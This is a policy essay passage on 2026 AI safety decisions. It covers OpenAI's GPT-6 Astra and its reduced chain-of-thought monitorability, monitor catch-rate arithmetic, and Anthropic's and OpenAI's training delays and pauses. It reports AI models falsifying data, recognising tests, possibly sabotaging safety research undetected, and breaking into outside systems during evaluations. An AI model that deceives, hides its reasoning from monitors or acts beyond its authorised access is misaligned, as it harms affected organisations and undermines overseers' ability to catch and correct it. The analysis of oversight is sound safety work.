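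In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes to the architecture did not cause the rise in controllability. That statement doesn't cover the loss of monitorability, much of which came from shorter reasoning. One would expect shorter reasoning from a model that does more work per token, whether it loops or is simply larger. OpenAI also found that controllability rose along with the ability to work without written reasoning, so the design could have contributed indirectly.

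A developer's options depend on why monitorability fell. If looping is the cause, the developer can restore monitorability by looping less and accepting a less efficient model. If the cause is greater capability in general, each new model will probably be harder to monitor than the last, and the developer must either hold back capability or find another safeguard. As of December 2025, OpenAI had seen no material loss of monitorability over two large reinforcement learning runs, though it warned that larger runs might differ. Astra's controllability rose markedly during reinforcement learning, and the company is still investigating why.

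### Can better behaviour make up for weaker oversight?

OpenAI's main argument for releasing Astra is that a well-behaved model needs less watching. Suppose a model commits $m$ serious violations and a monitor catches a share $s$ of them. The number it misses is

$$m(1-s).$$

A model can behave better and still do more undetected harm. If Sol commits 100 violations and the monitor catches 95%, it misses 5. Astra received 47% as many serious flags, so in this example it commits 47 violations. The monitor then has to catch about 89% of them to miss no more than 5. If it catches only 60%, as GPT-4o did without access to the reasoning, it misses about 19, nearly four times as many as with Sol. Astra still writes some reasoning, so the monitor may well catch more than 60% of its violations.

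The flags also came from a monitor. If this monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious violations but only 42% of Astra's, the two models would have committed about 81 each. Such a large difference in detection rates is unlikely for visible actions such as deleting files, because a monitor can detect many of those without reading the model's reasoning. It is more plausible for deliberately poor safety research, which would look like an honest mistake.

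Outside tests are also inconclusive. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra often identified the situation as a test, and Apollo had only three days, so it did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence that the model was aligned. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.

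Even if Astra's behaviour improved as much as the flags suggest, the improvement would justify the loss of monitorability only if OpenAI couldn't have achieved it without that loss. The company attributes the better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data and in how it graded answers during reinforcement learning, neither of which obviously requires less readable reasoning. It would be fairer to compare Astra with a model that had the same alignment training but wrote out more of its reasoning, and was perhaps slower or less capable as a result.

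### Unreliable, but hard to replace

One argument for accepting the loss of readable reasoning is that written reasoning was never fully reliable. OpenAI found in 2025 that most frontier reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, but monitors did very badly on one test of whether a model was trying to please the user. A model's reasoning can also omit what determined its answer. Baker and colleagues reply that an overseer needs only enough information to predict the behaviour it is worried about, not a complete account of how the model reached its decision. A monitor that catches 95% of cheating instead of 60% is useful even though it misses some.

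According to Gizmodo, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers co-wrote a mid-2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile". That fragility is a good reason to develop other safeguards, but it does little to justify giving up monitoring before they are ready.

OpenAI is studying several substitutes for reading a model's reasoning, including monitors that read the model's internal numbers and training models to confess misbehaviour. Monitoring a model's actions already works, and OpenAI thinks it would catch many highly destructive ones. But actions alone seldom show whether a model failed on purpose. In one of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw both actions and reasoning missed almost nothing, but that doesn't show that monitoring actions alone would be enough. The company admits "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will preserve confidence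 in monitoring as models improve.

Readable reasoning may also be hard to get back. Tech Brew reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators used the agents' written reasoning to reconstruct what had happened. If a model never wrote its reasoning down, its developer can't recover it after such an incident. The developer can train a more readable model, but that takes time, and by then its customers may depend on the cheaper, less readable one.

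Competition makes it even harder to return to readable reasoning. The column in Mint compares the situation to an arms race, in which each side's attempt to stay safe pushes the others to do the same. *Astra is hard to monitor* also discusses how to preserve monitorability and avoid a race to the bottom. A company that gives up readable reasoning first makes it harder for its rivals to keep theirs. A safety-focused developer should count that as part of the harm, even though developers usually cite the risk of inaction as a reason against caution.

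### Giving up a safeguard or declining a new one

If two developers release identical models with unreadable reasoning, the models carry the same risk, even if one developer gave up readable reasoning and the other never had it and declined to add it. A standard based on expected value therefore shouldn't treat the two decisions differently merely because of their history. Doing so would also discourage companies from trying new safeguards, since they might find it hard to drop the ones that didn't work.

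In practice, though, the evidence usually differs. The new measure in the first invented example had a 10% chance of working and a break-even ratio of 200. Suppose an existing safeguard would remove the same share of the risk at the same cost, but its record gives it a 90% chance of working. The break-even ratio falls to

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 \times 0.90 \times 0.05} \approx 22.$$

The developer should be about nine times as reluctant to drop this safeguard as to decline the new one, because it has better evidence that this one works.

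This formula omits two further differences. First, other safeguards may depend on the old one. For example, OpenAI uses written reasoning to find faults in its training tasks and to tell whether a model knows it is being tested, so losing that reasoning would weaken those checks too. Second, giving up readable reasoning too early is harder to correct than keeping it too long. Keeping it unnecessarily for one more model sacrifices some efficiency, but a developer that gives it up and turns out to need it may have to retrain the model while a poorly monitored version is already in use.

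These reasons justify putting the burden of proof on the person who wants to remove a safeguard, as the gross disproportion standard does, but they don't justify keeping every safeguard forever. If a new monitor of internal activity caught the same misbehaviour as the monitor that reads the written reasoning, in the same tests and including deliberate underperformance, the developer could reasonably let the model write out less of its reasoning. It should first run both monitors on the same model, while it can still compare their results.

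### Setting a limit before the next model

OpenAI has said that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. This is a fixed requirement, but it is easy to reinterpret because the limit has no number.

A limit on lost monitorability should be measured from a fixed level, such as the score of a particular past model, rather than from the previous model's score. Small losses of monitorability add up, just as small losses of capability do. If each new model's monitor caught 5% fewer violations, in relative terms, than the last one's, the share caught would fall from 95% to about 70% after six models.

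OpenAI has made such comparisons easier by publishing many of its monitorability tests. On its alignment blog, OpenAI says it hopes other developers will start reporting their results too, though some of the tests rely on private or restricted data. A developer could publish its minimum scores before training begins and test partly trained versions along the way. If a score fell below its minimum, the developer could reduce looping or change the training before paying for the finished model.

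## Delaying a model

A developer that isn't ready to train or release a model safely can wait until it is. The delay need not make the finished model any less capable. But competitors keep working in the meantime, and a less careful one may take the lead. This concern about competition applies more strongly to delay than to refusal training, filters or the other measures.

### Anthropic's six weeks

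Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that developers must slow AI development enough to keep it safe, though he calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. Before he published the essay at the end of November, Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. According to the Associated Press, he said that no particular security incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

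In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur describes how the company was using the time. Dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following them. Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It was also improving its pretraining data.

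Some of this work has to come before pretraining. Thieves can copy a model's parameters as soon as they exist, and later security work can't undo the theft. Better pretraining data does little for a model that has finished pretraining. If Anthropic had trained the model on schedule and delayed only its release, the staff would have had the same extra weeks, but too late to improve the pretraining data or to have security in place when the parameters were created.

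In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. Six weeks is only 6% to 12% of that. He also wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones.

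Six weeks is long compared with the gaps between companies. American developers are at most a few months apart, and Amodei says they rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six to twelve months. He has an interest in making the sacrifice look large, and the blogger thezvi, who often criticizes him, thinks the lead over China is larger. Progress has also sped up. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit that reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have a year earlier.

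OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate of the company's coding agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October, or about 3.3 points a month. If Anthropic's models improve at a similar rate, a six-week delay would put them roughly 4.5 points behind on this measure. That is more than the one-point loss in the opening example, but it lasts only until the delayed model arrives. If every later model is also six weeks late, the company stays about 4.5 points behind where it would have been.

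### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also has a rule that, for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. The rule is a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. It is meant to give people time to study a model before it helps build the next one.

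Amodei wants Congress to make all frontier developers wait much longer, for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

Suppose a developer finishes a new frontier model every 90 days. With a 14-day wait, each model can help with capabilities research for 76 days before its successor is ready, and with a 60-day wait, for 30 days. With a 90-day wait, no model would help build its immediate successor, because researchers would always be using the model before it. The legal version would therefore slow self-improvement far more than Anthropic's own rule does.

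Even the longer wait would set research back less than stopping it for 90 days, since researchers could keep using the previous model. They would lose only the new model's advantage over it.

Competition probably explains why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself. A law would make its American rivals wait too, so each day of delay would weaken its position much less. The gap between 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Anthropic thinks all companies should wait is perhaps the clearest sign of how much less caution a company will accept when it acts alone.

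Two weeks is still enough for some useful tests, and much longer than the three days Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. But Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. For example, a tool that finds faults in training runs could be used for safety work or other research, and researchers with a deadline will be tempted to classify it as safety work.

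### OpenAI's pauses and the model it withheld

OpenAI's delays mostly came after something had gone wrong. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its unreleased Astra model might be able to carry out extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both developments as background to the company's August slowdown.

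Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. It stopped many other tasks until it could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

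On 20 September, a fault in OpenAI's network settings gave a model in training limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, IT之家's Chinese-language report on OpenAI's later account of the incident. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

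About a week after the incident, OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, still cites GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

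The November post describes a more regular process. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by its own employees, and another before release to the public. During research, when OpenAI knows least about how well a model is aligned, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. It has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI accepts that these requirements slow its releases.

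Reviewing a model before employees use it makes sense, because delaying only the public release does not address the risks inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during an evaluation, so a later release date would not have prevented it.

The two training pauses total 25 days and Anthropic's delay lasted at least 42, but the pauses and the delay covered different work. The pauses are also easier to justify, because stopping to close a gap has a fairly clear benefit after a model has found a way out to the internet. Anthropic says that no incident prompted its delay, so the benefit is harder to identify. It had had incidents of its own, though, and KTVU reports that in July it disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations during evaluations.

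### How much computing power has moved to safety?

A figure of 20% has circulated. The headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* says that AI companies already devote 20% of their resources to alignment problems, but the Spanish article itself explains that this isn't what OpenAI meant. As Help Net Security reports, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the model activity it monitors. If running models took half of the company's computing power and OpenAI monitored half of that activity, the monitoring would add 5% to the total. (Those two shares are invented.)

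OpenAI recorded a 77% rise in weeks of staff work on safety and alignment from January to September, through both new hires and transfers. This doesn't show how much of its research work is on safety. If the total stayed the same, the share could have risen from 2% to 3.5%, or from 20% to 35%. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a push to improve security, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Neither these figures nor Anthropic's staff transfers show what share of computing power each company gives to safety.

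### How a delay could make the world less safe

The argument from competition has several steps. A careful developer delays its model, its rivals don't, and a less careful one takes the lead. That lead adds risk, perhaps because the rival is the first to build a truly dangerous model or because its success pushes other companies to hurry. The added risk is greater than the risk the delay removed, so the world would have been safer without the delay.

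Write $a$ for the fall in risk from the careful developer's own model, $s$ for the chance that the delay gives a less careful rival a lead that matters, and $g$ for the risk this would add. The delay raises the total risk if

$$s\,g > a.$$

Suppose a six-week delay lowers the risk from the developer's own model from 1% to 0.8%, but might let a less careful developer take the lead, which would add 2 percentage points of risk. The delay then increases the overall risk if the chance of it putting that developer in the lead is more than 10%.

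That may look likely when companies are so close together. If the developer's lead could equally well be anything from nothing to 13 weeks, there is a 46% chance that it is shorter than six weeks. But the rival that overtakes it may be just as careful, and it may have lost its lead again by the time it matters. If each of those has an even chance of working against the careful developer, $s$ is about 12% and the delay slightly increases the total risk. If a lead of a few weeks lasts long enough to matter only one time in five, $s$ is below 5% and the delay is worthwhile. (All of these inputs are invented.)

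The harm from a delay therefore depends largely on how long a lead lasts. When companies overtake each other every few months, being second for six weeks does little harm. Falling behind could matter more if AI systems take over more of the research. Amodei gives that danger as a reason for slowing down, but it is also the best reason to fear falling behind, because a company that gets ahead may use its better model to pull further ahead.

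The argument that a developer shouldn't wait because its rivals are less careful also deserves some suspicion, since every developer can make it. If three developers each believe the other two are less careful, at least two of them are wrong. Each knows its own precautions in detail but learns about its rivals' precautions mainly from their accidents. OpenAI admits that it increasingly makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

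Anthropic faced the same choice in 2022, when it finished training the first Claude in the summer and decided not to release it, partly to avoid starting a race. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, the race began anyway, and waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". If releasing Claude would have set off the same race, waiting delayed it by about three months, which counts against the common view that the episode proves holding back is pointless.

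### A promise that came to depend on rivals

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set a fixed requirement that the company would not release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safeguards. Anthropic later loosened some of the details. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of protection without having fully defined the fourth, despite promising in 2023 to do so first. Anthropic replied that it had since replaced that version of the policy.

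In February 2026 Anthropic made a much larger change by dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

The competition argument supports this change. If Anthropic kept an unconditional promise while its rivals went ahead, the most careful company could be absent just when models became most dangerous. But the new condition weakens the promise most in a close race, when a company is also most tempted to neglect safety. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant, so the policy gives it little protection against its own reasoning under pressure. That protection was one of the main attractions of a fixed requirement.

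The November delay seems to have gone beyond what the policy required. Amodei didn't claim that Anthropic was far ahead, and he put the usual gap between American companies at a few months. Anthropic was therefore willing to wait without a large lead, as long as it could choose how long.

### A lead that nobody spends

A careful developer usually says that it wants to be ahead so that it has time to be cautious. That makes sense only if it sometimes gives up part of its lead. A developer that is 12 weeks ahead can wait six weeks and still be first. If it refuses every delay to protect its lead, the lead adds no safety work and serves only to keep someone else out of first place.

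According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A developer could plan such a delay by deciding in advance to use, for example, half of its estimated lead. If it estimated a lead of eight weeks, it would wait four, and would still be ahead if the true lead were five.

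A developer in second or third place has no lead to absorb a delay, so it may fall further behind and lose customers and influence. But its delay doesn't put a careless rival in front if that rival was already there. Between mid-October and 18 November, Google released four versions of Gemini 4, and it says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. If Google was already ahead, Anthropic's six-week delay probably did less to change who leads than people who make the argument assume.

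### Whether rivals follow

The competition argument also assumes that a rival will do the same thing whether or not the careful developer waits. Amodei disputes this. He thinks a company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible, so that others copy them to attract staff and customers. He asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

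Some rivals have followed Anthropic's lead. After Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released similar ones, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. But a rival gives up more by copying a delay than by copying a policy. OpenAI's August pause came before Anthropic's delay, so Anthropic may have followed OpenAI, or both may have been responding to the same incidents.

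Other companies did not slow down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration, and Google kept releasing models that autumn. If even one large company ignores the example, it can take the lead.

But the example needn't persuade everyone. In the calculation above, a delay that is neutral on its own becomes worthwhile if it might also lead another developer to wait. If waiting would remove 0.2 points of risk from that developer's model too, a 25% chance that they wait adds 0.05 points to the benefit, a quarter of what the delay achieves directly.

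### Making everyone wait

A law could remove much of the disadvantage by imposing the same delay on every developer. Amodei proposes letting governments block the training or release of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. OpenAI also wants shared standards, so that companies that take more care don't fall behind. It suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and has published its own progress on it even though rivals could learn from it.

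American companies could agree on a common pace, but Amodei notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Even with an agreement, they would still be competing with Chinese developers. If American developers are six to twelve months ahead, a single 90-day delay would use up between a quarter and a half of their lead. The proposed wait would use up less, since it restricts only what researchers may do with the newest model. But it would recur with each new model, so the losses could add up.

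Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan makes the regulator a single point of failure. Freedom Bunker quotes his complaint that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could shut it down. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Rules for frontier developers needn't burden a small company that builds on other people's models, but they would make it more expensive to become a frontier developer.

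Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* criticised an earlier essay in which Amodei wanted to start with transparency laws, even though he expected powerful AI within one or two years. His new proposals are far stronger, but they could still take years to become law, and a developer with a model to train in January has to decide without them.

### Is testing cheap?

Scott Alexander, the essayist behind Astral Codex Ten, has estimated that safety testing costs around 1% as much as training a model. If he is right, a law requiring testing would barely slow developers, and they could adopt the same tests voluntarily. Rohit Krishnan, another essayist, argues that the true burden is larger because of friction, meaning the waiting, paperwork and disruption that a safety requirement brings.

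Suppose a model costs £1 billion to train and £10 million to test, which is 1% of the training cost. If the tests delay release by two weeks, and the model would make £10 million of profit a day, the company loses £140 million, or 14% of the training cost. In this invented example, the delay costs 14 times as much as the tests. The company can avoid some of this loss by starting tests on partly trained versions, and customers who have to wait may buy later.

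OpenAI's experience in 2026 gives Krishnan some support. Moving its research to more secure systems took a great deal of engineering and, by its own account, caused significant costs and delays. It also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects. A budget for testing wouldn't include the effects of the move or the pause. But these costs and delays came mostly from repairing weak security after an incident, and some of them should not recur, so they don't show that Alexander is wrong about the cost of the tests.

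British nuclear regulation is a better warning, because each small requirement there seemed affordable and companies accepted it to avoid an argument. An AI developer can check for the same problem by recording how many days each safety review delays a model, as well as how much it costs. If a test costs 1% of the training budget but delays the model by a month, the developer should first look for a quicker test.

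### Too little, or for the wrong reasons

Some critics think Anthropic is doing far too little. Thezvi agrees with much of what Amodei asks of governments, but calls the "top" Anthropic is racing to "woefully inadequate". If that is right, the strategy isn't worthwhile, because it speeds up the race to build very powerful AI and only gets other developers to copy precautions that won't be enough. He adds that Anthropic could set the same example from second place. Amodei partly agrees, saying the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less well.

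Thezvi also finds no explanation of why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or of how the company would notice if it couldn't. Amodei has promised to stop in that case, but the promise is worth little without a description of the evidence that would trigger it. Thezvi repeats Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. An answer would show how much of his opposition to a pause rests on competition and how much on the benefits he expects from AI.

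Others suspect that Anthropic's caution is a commercial tactic. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of spreading fear to shape regulation in its favour. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the charge but judged that Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who accepts that the staff are genuinely worried but objects that a company that warns about AI while building it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it.

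Outsiders cannot easily judge sincerity, and a measure that benefits a company can still be right. It is more useful to ask whether the delay happened as described. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts, and that the company alone decides when it is ready. The author still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences.

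Anthropic could tell outside evaluators working inside the company, in advance, the planned date of each large training run and the conditions for starting it, then let them report whether it kept to the plan. The evaluators would need enough access to check, but according to thezvi, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has let its evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets.

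### Shareholders

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raised $81 billion, and published Amodei's essay 11 days later. The shares rose by 15.9% on the day the essay was published, despite the six-week delay.

This reveals little about what investors think of caution. The prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed that Anthropic was delaying a new model "for more than a month", so the delay was mostly old news. Tech Trenches adds that index funds had to buy the shares that day because the index provider MSCI was adding them to its global indexes. Customers also hadn't lost anything yet. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and if a model starts pretraining in January instead of November, customers will notice only months later, if at all.

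The pressure is likely to be greater when a delay affects products a company already sells. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, which could reduce its income sooner than the training delay could. Before the listing, the company could explain such a decision privately to a few investors. Now shareholders can sell within minutes of hearing about it, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep employees it pays partly in shares.

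January will be a harder test than November was. If the security and alignment work isn't finished, Anthropic will have to tell its shareholders about a second delay, perhaps while Google and OpenAI are releasing new models. It has said that it will wait if it isn't satisfied. That promise would be easier to keep if Anthropic wrote down which results would satisfy it and gave the list to its outside evaluators before anyone knew the consequences of another delay.
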